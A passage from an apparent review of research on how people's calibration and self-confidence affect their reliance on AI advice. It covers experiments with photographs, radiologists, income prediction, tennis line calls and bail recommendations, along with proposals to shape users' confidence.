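About 80% of participants in this experiment were overconfident, so better calibration mostly meant less overconfidence. More confident participants lost most on faces where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident ones lost most where it was wrong. This is better evidence than He and colleagues' that overconfidence causes people to miss good advice, because doing badly by chance on one set of photographs could not by itself lower someone's gain on another. Calibration made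 no difference to the accuracy of people who never saw the AI, so it seems to have mattered specifically for using advice.

However, Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the AI, not calibration. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or better with probabilities, and these traits, rather than calibration, may help them use advice. Controlling for scores on a short intelligence test did not change the result, so general intelligence is an unlikely explanation, but others remain possible.

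The same caution applies to the paper's estimate of how better calibration could affect inequality, which assumes that people who learned to be well calibrated would benefit as much as those who already were. Without AI, a participant at the 75th percentile of predicted accuracy was 5.8 points ahead of one at the 25th. With AI, the gap was 3.9 points, and the model predicts that it would have been 2.3 points if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The gap would shrink because the least able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated.

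### The test with radiologists

Judging ages from photographs takes no training, so the result might not apply to professionals. Daniel Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, checked this in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* using data from the 227 radiologists Agarwal and colleagues had studied. He counted a radiologist as correct when her probability for an abnormality was on the same side of 50% as the average probability from the original study's experts. To reduce bias from regression to the mean, he measured her ability and calibration on patients other than the one used to measure her unassisted accuracy in the comparison.

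The results point in the same direction as Caplin and colleagues'. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate than others with similar calibration gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI. Those who were one standard deviation better calibrated than others with similar accuracy gained 0.49 points more. These differences are small, but so was the average gain, from 90.1% to 90.6%. There was less room for improvement than with the photographs.

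The link between ability and gain depends on accounting for calibration. When Martin looked at accuracy alone, less accurate radiologists did not gain significantly more (p = 0.052), whereas less able participants in the photograph experiment did. Weaker radiologists also tended to be worse calibrated, which may have hidden some of the advantage of having more to gain.

The link with calibration is also less secure than in the original experiment. It lost statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), when he used only cases with the patient's clinical history (p = 0.24), and when he measured calibration separately at ten levels of confidence (p = 0.24). In most of these checks, better calibration still went with a larger gain, so the data may be too noisy to show whether the link holds. In June 2026, Martin subtitled *Revisiting the ABCs of Working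 with AI* "A Replication with Radiologists" and presented the earlier results as replicated. A later version drops that subtitle and limits its main claim to associations found in the primary analysis.

### How AI changes people's confidence in themselves

Working with an AI can also change people's self-confidence, which these studies treat as something people bring to the work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it displayed averaged 80.4%.

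During the middle stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. This effect partly wore off in the last stage, when the AI was gone, but their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Their accuracy did not change significantly, so getting better at the task does not explain why they became more confident.

Half of the participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence drifted less toward the AI's, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in drift between groups in which the AI advised the participant, groups in which the more confident of the two decided, and groups in which the participant only watched the AI decide. They suggest that people imitate an AI's confidence as they do other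 people's.

For most participants, the drift towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse. Participants were right about 64% of the time when they worked alone. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same movement improved their calibration. More accurate participants were slightly more confident at the start (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation was close to zero in the later stages.

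When the AI acted as adviser, participants with poorer calibration more often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one, and they were less accurate overall. They also followed wrong advice less often, as one would expect of overconfident people. In a related experiment, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped participants calibrate their self-confidence. Those participants more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's.

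Every participant in Li and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how people's own confidence would have changed without it. Most people started less confident than the AI, and their confidence might have moved closer to 80% simply because they grew used to the task. The researchers reject the idea that people merely became more confident, because some who started above the AI's level came down. But regression to the mean could also explain why some of the highest ratings fell. A group that made all 120 predictions alone would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI.

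### Overestimating results achieved with AI

Fernandes and colleagues studied how people judge work they have done with an AI. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT with help from ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated their own score, as well as what they would have scored without help and what ChatGPT would have scored alone. The comparison group was 3,543 people who had earlier answered the same questions without AI.

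| Score out of 20 | Actual | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| People with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |

ChatGPT helped people considerably, but they still thought they had got 3.5 more questions right than they had. One reason may be that they overestimated ChatGPT by even more than they overestimated themselves, as the table shows, so someone who mostly accepted its answers would expect a high score. Before they started, participants had expected to get 16.0 questions right, and answering the questions did not correct their overestimate. They were also only slightly more confident in their right answers (82 on a scale of 0 to 100) than in their wrong ones (77).

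People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared in the researchers' model when people used AI, because even the best performers overestimated. The 22 people with the highest scores got 16 right and, on average, thought they had got 17.7. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on these experiments, argues that AI breaks the usual connection between the quality of someone's work and their competence. A novice who writes a weak essay alone has some evidence of her limits, but she loses that evidence if an AI makes the essay good.

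A second study with 452 people, including a new group who worked without AI, gave similar results. Participants were promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, so carelessness about the estimates is unlikely to explain the results. Aalto University reports that most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, so they seldom asked it to reconsider or explain an answer.

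It is less clear that using AI makes people overestimate themselves more than they otherwise would. People often overestimate their scores without AI, and the result may not hold for other tasks. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Every group underestimated its scores by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions, and the groups that had used AI did not differ significantly from the group that hadn't.

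### Why self-confidence is not a fixed input

Overestimating one's own ability and overestimating one's results with AI probably affect reliance in opposite ways. A lawyer who wrongly thinks she can spot a bad argument better than an AI can will reject too much of its advice. If she thinks the memos they write together are nearly always right, she has little reason to check them and will accept too much. The same person can make both mistakes, so researchers need to say which kind of confidence they are measuring. The estimates in He and colleagues' study mixed the two because they concerned final answers after advice.

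In the models in the previous section, reliance depends on how a person's confidence in her own answer compares with her confidence in the AI. If the AI changes both, its effect on reliance is hard to predict. Suppose a clinician is 70% sure of her diagnoses and believes the AI is right 75% of the time, so she switches to its answer when they disagree. The AI regularly displays 85% confidence, and after some weeks her own confidence rises to 78%. If her opinion of the AI has not changed, she now keeps her own answer when they disagree. If she has also come to believe that the AI is right 85% of the time, she still switches. The same display can therefore reduce her reliance or leave it unchanged, depending on how much it changes each belief.

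This also complicates the three-step experiment. By the fortieth case, participants' confidence ratings may reflect the confidence the AI showed in the previous 39, even if they give each rating before seeing the advice. Researchers who treat those ratings as independent of the AI could mistake an effect of earlier advice for a stable personal trait. Measuring confidence once at the start would avoid that problem but miss any later change.

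Reliance can also change the beliefs that led to it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. Using AI on only two tasks made their estimates worse, and they then chose to use it more often on later tasks. So a survey that found frequent users were the most convinced of AI's benefits could not show whether that belief caused their use or resulted from it.

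## How could a machine's verdict on the user change reliance?

Suppose a clinic's software starts to flag diagnoses that are probably wrong, and a month later one clinician follows its advice more often than she used to. The flags could have caused this in at least five ways:

- Self-knowledge: she has become less sure of her own diagnoses.
- Credibility: she has come to think better of the software.
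- Incentives: some mistakes now cause her more trouble than others, so she avoids those.
- Cover: she expects less blame for a mistake if she made it on the software's advice.
- Learning: a month of flags has changed her skill or how much care she takes.

No established theory connects these explanations. They come from separate research in psychology, computer science and economics. Much of that research is about advice or review in general, so some of the steps linking a machine's verdict to reliance are inferences.

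### Self-knowledge

Under Lee and Moray's model, a verdict that lowers someone's self-confidence should make her rely on AI more. How much more depends on her initial confidence. Suppose she believes an AI is right 80% of the time. A verdict that lowers her usual confidence in her own answers from 95% to 85% changes none of her decisions, while one that lowers it from 85% to 75% makes her accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree. Praise that raises it from 75% to 85% has the opposite effect. Either change helps her only if it puts her confidence on the same side of 80% as her actual accuracy.

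An AI can change people's self-confidence even without assessing them. Li and colleagues found that participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that self-confidence rose more over a task among people randomly assigned to receive AI advice than among those who received none, although the two groups' self-confidence did not differ overall. People who relied more on the advice also gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI, so higher self-confidence need not mean less reliance.

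### Credibility

A clinician who learns that software disagrees with her diagnosis can doubt either the diagnosis or the software. Suppose she thinks the software is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). It then flags one of her diagnoses as wrong. If there are only two possible diagnoses and her errors are independent of the software's, Bayes' rule gives these results:

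| Her confidence before the flag | Her confidence after it | Chance that the software is good (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 47% |
| 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 30% |

The surer she was that she was right, the more the flag should lower her trust in the software. If she was 60% sure, she mostly doubts herself, but if she was 90% sure, she still thinks she was right and now expects the software to be right 69% of the time instead of 75%. The same flag can therefore lead one person to rely more on the software and another to rely less on it.

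In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge an AI in this way. In their first experiment, 301 people read about couples at real speed-dating events and predicted whether one partner wanted to meet the other again. Participants followed the three-step procedure and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. For the first 20 predictions, Lu and Yin chose cases on which people in a pilot study had mostly agreed with one another and felt confident. They had the AI give the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the participant's group, but kept its accuracy at 70% in every group.

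The last ten cases were harder, and all participants saw the same advice. Those whose AI had agreed with the majority every time switched to its answer more often than those whose AI had agreed only 40% of the time, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it was no better. They were more willing to follow it even when it was wrong.

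Agreement with an AI can still be a sensible cue to its accuracy. If their errors are independent, someone who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 74% of questions and with a 60%-accurate AI on only 56%. But someone who is right half the time will agree with both on half the questions, so they can't use agreement to tell which AI is more accurate. If the person and the AI share a bias, frequent agreement may only mean that they make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own limits may rely too much on an AI that shares their biases and too little on one that could correct them.

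Once people knew how accurate the AI was, how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect on whether they followed it. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then followed the more accurate AI more. When the AI was 80% accurate, people seemed to follow it slightly less if it had agreed with them more, though this difference could easily be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI began to doubt themselves.

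An AI's accuracy score is also a rough assessment of the user. Someone who disagreed with an AI on 10 of 20 yes-or-no questions, and then learns that it was right on 16, must have got between 6 and 14 right. If they disagreed on only 4, they must have got between 12 and 20 right. This assessment may mislead, though, because a participant who gave the majority's answer every time was right on 14 questions, whichever AI she had.

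A third experiment, with 402 people, suggests that participants compared the AI with themselves. Lu and Yin varied how confident people were likely to feel on the questions where they and the AI agreed or disagreed. Disagreeing confidently with the AI reduced reliance only among people who had mostly agreed with it on questions they found easy. Those who had agreed with it on hard questions tended to give lower estimates of both the AI's accuracy and their own. The gap between these two estimates followed much the same pattern as reliance. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 participants who had agreed with the AI on at most 8 of 12 questions, so this result is less secure than the first experiment's.

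Later studies suggest limits to the cue but don't repeat the test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people who got feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant to people who got none. Without feedback, people's reliance did not change systematically over repeated conversations, although their ratings somewhat reflected the differences between the assistants. Thinking better of an AI may therefore not lead someone to follow it more.

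People also don't always want an AI that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose which of three AI advisers they would ask about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which decision each person's values favoured. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. When participants chose an adviser for new tasks, such as drafting a message, their preferences shifted towards one that matched both their values and their decision. These choices don't show whose advice people would have followed.

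An AI's agreement may also affect someone's opinion of the AI without affecting their view of the case. In a study by Kovach and colleagues, participants barely changed their beliefs when the AI confirmed a view they held firmly.

### Incentives

A check on people's decisions can change what they decide even if it doesn't change what they believe. Suppose a tennis official thinks there is a probability p that a ball landed out. Let C_out be the cost to her of wrongly calling "out" and C_in the cost of wrongly calling "in". Calling "out" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_out, and calling "in" has an expected cost of p × C_in. She should therefore call "out" when

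p > C_out / (C_in + C_out)

If both mistakes are equally bad, an official should call a ball out when they are more than 50% sure it was out. If wrongly calling "out" becomes twice as bad as wrongly calling "in", the threshold rises to 67%, so an official who is 60% sure the ball was out should now call it in.

Review can worsen the consequences of one kind of wrong call more than the other. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* explains that reversing a wrong "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Review can matter even if it catches only some errors. If any wrong call does an official 1 unit of harm, the reversal of a wrong "out" call adds 4 units, and players get a quarter of wrong "out" calls reversed, then the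 expected harm from a wrong "out" call doubles to 2 units. Officials' close calls shifted towards "in" after review began.

The same change in costs would affect how officials responded to advice, if they had any before the call. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time advises an official who believes it:

| Her belief before advice that the ball was out | AI's advice | Her belief afterwards | Call if both errors cost the same | Call if a wrong "out" costs twice as much |
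|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Out | 63% | Out | In |
| 85% | In | 59% | Out | In |

When a wrong "out" call has worse consequences, an umpire rejects some advice to call "out" that she would otherwise have accepted, and accepts some advice to call "in" that she would otherwise have rejected. A researcher who counted only correct calls might conclude that she relied too little on the AI in the first case and too much in the second, even though her beliefs about the ball and the AI haven't changed.

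### Cover

Advice can also change the consequences of a mistake, because a person may get more blame for an error made against a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* by adding a penalty for being wrong after departing from the algorithm's recommendation. They suggest the penalty could come from audits, public criticism, or people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly when they compare the result with what they would have got by complying.

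For example, suppose a doctor considers missing a serious infection nine times as bad as ordering a needless test. By the same reasoning as for the tennis official, she should order the test when the probability of infection exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose her software then recommends the test, and missing an infection against its recommendation would be twice as bad for her as missing one otherwise. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 18), or about 5%. If she thinks the probability is 7%, even after taking the recommendation into account, she will order a test that she considers unnecessary.

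A verdict on the doctor's own decision could work the same way. A warning that she was wrong to send a patient home without a test is in effect a recommendation to order one, and it may stay on record if she ignores it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people are penalized for departing from recommendations, they follow them too closely, so they make less use of what only they know. They propose giving recommendations less often if people are afraid to depart from them, or giving none when the algorithm is unsure.

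*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested whether recommendations affect decisions beyond the information they contain. Judges in Kentucky could already hear whether a points-based checklist rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release everyone rated low or moderate without money bail. The ratings stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Because judges already had the rating behind the recommendation, it should have made no difference if they used it only as information. If it also protected them from blame, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

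Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for these defendants, compared with those rated high-risk. Part of the rise may have come from the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation also seemed to affect decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whose low ratings would have given judges almost no new information.

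Albright considers these results consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when they follow a recommendation. The results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that feeling less exposed to blame was the reason. Judges may instead have taken the new law as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

Elections offer another test because they change how closely the public watches judges without changing the information an algorithm uses. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed court appearances and rearrests changed little, so the extra compliance doesn't seem to have improved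 their decisions.

### Learning

Repeated verdicts may also improve or worsen a person's own answers. A clinician who learns which infections she often misdiagnoses may get better at diagnosing them, and should then follow the AI less in those cases. But if she leaves the software to catch her mistakes, she may get worse and come to need it more. Care can change separately from skill. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* notes that workers may take less care if they expect a system to correct them, or more if it exposes their errors in public. It also cites work by Sungwoo Cho on whether baseball umpires lose skill after automated assistance.

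Taking less care can be a reasonable response to a safety net. Suppose a worker makes an error in 10% of tasks, and each error that gets through is as bad for her as losing 100 minutes. A five-minute check finds every error, saving her 10 minutes per task on average, so it is worthwhile. Then her employer introduces software that catches 60% of errors with no downside for her. Her check now saves only 4 minutes per task, less than the time it takes, so she stops doing it, and the share of tasks with an error in the final work rises from zero to 4%. She would keep checking if each correction by the software embarrassed her enough.

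### When the adviser is also the assessor

When the same system advises and assesses a person, counting its opinion twice can change her confidence a great deal. In the earlier infection example, disagreement from an AI that is right 80% of the time should have lowered a clinician's confidence in "viral" from 70% to 37%. Suppose the AI then adds that her answer is wrong. This adds no information, so her confidence should stay at 37%. If she treats it as separate evidence and applies Bayes' rule again, her confidence will fall to 13%.

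This double counting can also change her decision. If she had been 90% sure, the AI's advice should have lowered her confidence to 69%, and she should have kept her answer. Counting the advice twice lowers it to 36%, so she switches. Double counting can also make her too confident. If the AI agrees with her and then praises her diagnosis, she may go from 70% to 97% sure, when the evidence supports at most 90%.

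These figures are illustrative, not experimental, but people do make related mistakes. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and participants in the used-car experiment were more willing to accept GPT-5.1's overall verdict when they saw that two of its partial verdicts agreed.

By contrast, a verdict based on how her earlier patients fared can justify a large fall in her confidence. If it shows that she is right about only 60% of such infections, she should start out 60% confident instead of 70%, and drop to 27% when the AI disagrees.

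An AI that grades people against its own answers can also teach them, over time, not to override it even when they have good reason to. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician was right and the AI was wrong about 10. If the AI graded her, it would mark those 10 diagnoses as errors and any wrong diagnosis they shared as correct.

### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations could account for the clinician who follows her software more often after a month of flags, but each also predicts something that the others do not:

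| Explanation | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Her confidence in her first answers falls although her accuracy doesn't, and she also gives more weight to advice from colleagues |
| Credibility | She gives more weight to this software's advice but not to anyone else's, and her confidence in her first answers stays the same |
| Incentives | Her stated probabilities stay the same, but she chooses the diagnosis with the less costly error more often, even without advice |
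| Cover | She follows the software more only when others can see what it recommended, even if the recommendation tells her nothing new |
| Learning | Her accuracy without advice changes; if the cause is skill, the change lasts after the flags stop, whereas care may recover quickly |

Observing all this would take an unusually thorough experiment. Researchers would have to record her probabilities before and after advice, give her some cases without advice and some with advice from another source, vary who can see the recommendations, and test her again after the flags stop. Court records like Albright's contain the judges' decisions but not their beliefs.

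Even if a study found that flags had no effect on reliance, the result would be hard to interpret. A flag might lower a clinician's confidence in both herself and the software, and the effects on reliance could cancel out.

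## Can estimates of the user's accuracy correct reliance?

A system that can estimate how often its user is right could use the estimate in two ways. It could show her the estimate so that she adjusts her self-confidence, and therefore how much she relies on the system. Or it could adjust its advice instead, for example by withholding an answer when she is probably right without it. Either might help the clinician in the earlier example, who felt 85% sure of her diagnoses but was right about only 65% of them. Researchers have tried both, mostly with members of the public doing short online tasks.

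### Expected calibration error

Correcting someone's self-confidence requires a measure of how far off it is. The three experiments in *Are You Really Sure?* use expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

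Suppose a clinician makes 20 diagnoses. She holds ten of them with 60% confidence and gets 8 right, and holds the other ten with 90% confidence and gets 7 right. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 20 percentage points in both groups, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. But by Caplin and colleagues' simpler measure, the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, she would be perfectly calibrated, because both are 75%.

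If an AI is right 75% of the time, a doctor who compares that figure with her own confidence will give up the diagnoses she holds with 60% confidence, where she is more accurate than the AI, and keep those she holds with 90% confidence, where she is less accurate.

But a low ECE does not guarantee good reliance. Someone who is 75% sure of every answer and right on 75% of them has an ECE of zero, but she cannot use her confidence to decide which answers to give up. ECE is also unreliable when people answer few questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives four answers with 75% confidence will get exactly three right only 42% of the time, so she will usually appear miscalibrated.

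### Misplaced confidence and misplaced reliance

The first experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* tested whether calibration and reliance were linked, without trying to change either. Ninety-four people followed the three-step procedure to predict whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI predicted 15 of the 20 correctly. When participants disagreed with the AI, their final answers were wrong more often if they had been sure of a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. One would expect this if people tend to keep the answers they are sure of.

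Participants with a higher ECE tended to show more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). The researchers measured under-reliance as how often a participant's final answer was wrong when the AI was right, and over-reliance as how often it was wrong when the AI was also wrong. Someone who is bad at the task will therefore tend to score high on both, and will probably have a high ECE too, unless their confidence is as low as their accuracy. The correlations may partly reflect skill, and the researchers caution that they don't prove causation.

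About half of the participants also saw how confident the AI was in each prediction. They over-relied less than the others did but under-relied more, and neither their accuracy nor their calibration was significantly better. The researchers concluded that showing the AI's confidence is not enough if people misjudge their own.

### Three remedies for misplaced confidence

In a second experiment, 241 people made income predictions without any AI, so that its advice could not affect their confidence. After ten ordinary predictions, they made 20 more in one of four groups. One group had no remedy, and the other three had the following:

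| Remedy | What participants did | ECE compared with no remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite | Before rating their confidence, they named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower | Participants found it more complex and mentally demanding |
| Betting | Before rating their confidence, they staked up to 10 coins on their answer, with 200 coins worth $1 | No significant difference | It needs a system of rewards |
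| Feedback on calibration | Beforehand, they made 20 extra predictions, saw after each one whether their confidence matched the result, and then saw a summary | Lower | It takes extra time and needs cases with known answers |

The researchers suggest that betting failed because the coins were worth too little. The betting rules may also have contributed. A right answer won the number of coins staked and a wrong answer lost the same number, so betting b coins on an answer with probability p of being right gains b × (2p − 1) coins on average. For any p above 50%, the average gain is highest at the maximum stake of 10 coins. Someone who wanted the largest expected bonus should therefore have bet all 10 whether she was 55% or 95% sure, so she had no incentive to work out how sure she was beyond 50%.

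People given any of the three remedies were more accurate than people given none, perhaps because the remedies led them to think harder. The feedback group had also seen the right answers to 20 more cases, so its members may simply have learned more about who earns what.

People without a remedy had the worst calibration, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people who argued the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Users who need a remedy may therefore see no reason to accept one, especially if it is as tiring as arguing against themselves.

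### Better calibration, but not clearly better reliance

The researchers chose feedback for the third experiment, which had improved calibration without making the task less pleasant. The feedback concerned people's confidence in single answers, unlike He and colleagues' tutorial for people who overestimate themselves. Of the 117 participants, 57 had a feedback session first and 60 did not. Everyone then followed the three-step procedure with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right 75% of the time.

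The participants who had received feedback were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. Their final answers were more accurate than the other group's, and they under-relied on the AI less, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower.

The fall in under-reliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because under-reliance also falls whenever people's first answers improve. Suppose an AI is right on 15 questions, and people keep their own answer in 73% of disagreements. If their first answers to 5 of those questions are wrong, they will end up wrong on about 24% of the 15. If only 3 first answers are wrong, the figure falls to about 15%, although people treat the AI's advice as before.

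Participants who had received feedback gave better first answers than the other group, with 78% correct before they saw any advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they did not switch significantly more or less often than the other group, and were not significantly more likely to end up with the right answer. The feedback clearly helped people make predictions, but the experiment provides little evidence that it helped them use advice.

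The researchers offer several reasons why over-reliance did not fall. Calibration may not have improved enough, and choosing the more confident side leads to errors when the AI is confidently wrong. Participants who had received feedback made more errors than the others on cases where the AI was either confident and wrong or unsure and right. But if the cases had the same mix as in the first experiment, the AI was highly confident in only one of its five wrong answers, so confident errors can't explain much of the result. With just five wrong answers per participant, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest fall in over-reliance.

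### Shaping self-confidence

Calibration moves a person's confidence towards their accuracy. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes self-confidence shaping, which moves confidence to whatever level would lead to the best decision. The authors estimate that this could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%.

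The estimate comes from 121 people in Britain who read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They gave a first answer on a slider, which also recorded their confidence, and then saw an AI's prediction. Takayanagi and colleagues split the answers at the median confidence and compared how often people switched to the AI's prediction when they had disagreed with it:

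| | Switched when confident | Switched when less confident | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 27.9% | 41.2% | 47.6%, from lowering confidence |
| AI wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% | 51.6%, from raising confidence |

The claimed gains are relative differences between these switching rates, not increases in accuracy. An increase from 27.9% to 41.2% is a relative rise of nearly half, but it would add only about 13 right answers for every 100 disagreements in which the person was confident and the AI was right. The comparison also did not test the effect of changing anyone's confidence. People may have been less confident about companies that were harder to judge, or more hesitant in general, and either could also have affected how often they switched.

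Takayanagi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect control over people's confidence is unrealistic. The two gains also require the system to detect when the AI is wrong, so that it can lower confidence in some cases and raise it in others. A system that could do that could simply correct the AI's prediction. If the system instead lowered confidence whenever a person who felt sure disagreed with the AI, and the switching rates changed as in the table, people would accept 13.3 percentage points more of the right advice and 22.3 points more of the wrong advice. That would improve accuracy only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of those disagreements.

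The researchers' models used facts about the participant and the text to predict whether the participant's confidence would be high or low. They were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system could use these predictions to identify users who feel unsure, but not to tell whether their doubt is justified. The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary, keeping the facts the same. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one, though the correlation between the strength of the tone and confidence was only 0.22.

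They suggest that a system could detect experts who are too unsure of themselves and raise their confidence by rewriting the summaries they read. An investor would then feel surer without having learned anything new about the company, and perhaps without knowing why, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to her. The rewritten summary could also make her more certain of a wrong prediction, because the tone of a text may change her answer as well as her confidence in it.

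### Performance feedback and compliance at work

Employees have more reason than participants in experiments to care whether feedback is flattering, and it may affect their willingness to cooperate as well as their self-confidence. Wei, Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Toward Artificial Intelligence Compliance*, followed 303 employees over time, using surveys, personnel records and system logs. Positive feedback on employees' performance increased their compliance with their organisation's AI policies, and negative feedback reduced it. Both effects were stronger in employees with a strong "AI identity", roughly meaning that they saw using AI as part of who they were. A randomised experiment supported these results, so they are probably not due only to compliant employees receiving better feedback.

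Wei and colleagues' findings suggest that an employer who tells people how often they are wrong, hoping that they will then use AI as instructed, may get less cooperation. The findings don't show that criticism makes people reject good advice, because complying with a policy is different from relying on advice. An employee can follow every rule about when to use a system and still reject most of its suggestions, and some policies restrict the use of AI. For the same reason, the findings need not conflict with Lee and Moray's model, which might predict more reliance on AI if criticism lowers self-confidence.

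### Learning caution from a cautious AI

People might also correct their self-confidence without feedback on their performance. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifts towards that of an AI they work with, which made most of their participants more overconfident. An AI that displayed less confidence might make people less overconfident.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this idea with 300 people who had no training in the task. They looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI or feedback.

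All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy and were therefore close to 0% or 100% for most cells. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

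Participants in all three groups began by giving probabilities that were far too extreme. Those who saw the cautious probabilities were better calibrated by the final stage. Their average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 0.063 to 0.041, equivalent to a typical gap falling from about 25 percentage points to 20, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.046. Calibration hardly changed in the other two groups.

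People did not learn from the cautious probabilities which cells were hard to judge. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in every group, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that people who saw probabilities had become better at being less certain about difficult cells. They seem to have become less certain about all cells. The test had no AI, so it couldn't measure how this would affect reliance. A general loss of certainty would probably make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, as a lower decision threshold would. Copying a cautious AI could also worsen the calibration of someone who was already underconfident.

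A display that improves people's calibration may also mislead them about the AI. Suppose an AI displays 70% confidence for a set of images on which it is right 90% of the time. Someone who is well calibrated and 80% sure of the opposite answer will keep her answer when she should switch to the AI's. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* therefore proposes keeping the model's calibrated probability separate from the teaching signal, always making the probability available, and disclosing any change to the signal. It is unclear whether a cautious display would still work if learners knew that it understated the AI's confidence. The final stage was part of the same session, so the effect may also fade over time.

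### Predicting who is more likely to be right

A system can use an estimate of the user's accuracy without changing her confidence. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) object to designs that warn people whenever the AI's confidence is low. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a case and the user has a 52% chance, a warning will push her towards her own answer, which is less likely to be right. They wanted a system to compare both chances in each case. They could not use people's own confidence to estimate their chance of being right, because a small study they ran had found it unrelated to accuracy.

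Their method first works out how a person makes decisions. Each participant made 20 income predictions without help, and the system turned these into a set of if-then rules, for example that people over a certain age with enough years of education earn more than $50,000. Participants could correct any rules that didn't reflect their thinking. To estimate someone's chance of being right about a new person, the system finds the ten most similar people whose incomes are known, applies the rules to them, and counts how often the rules give the right answer. Less similar people count for less:

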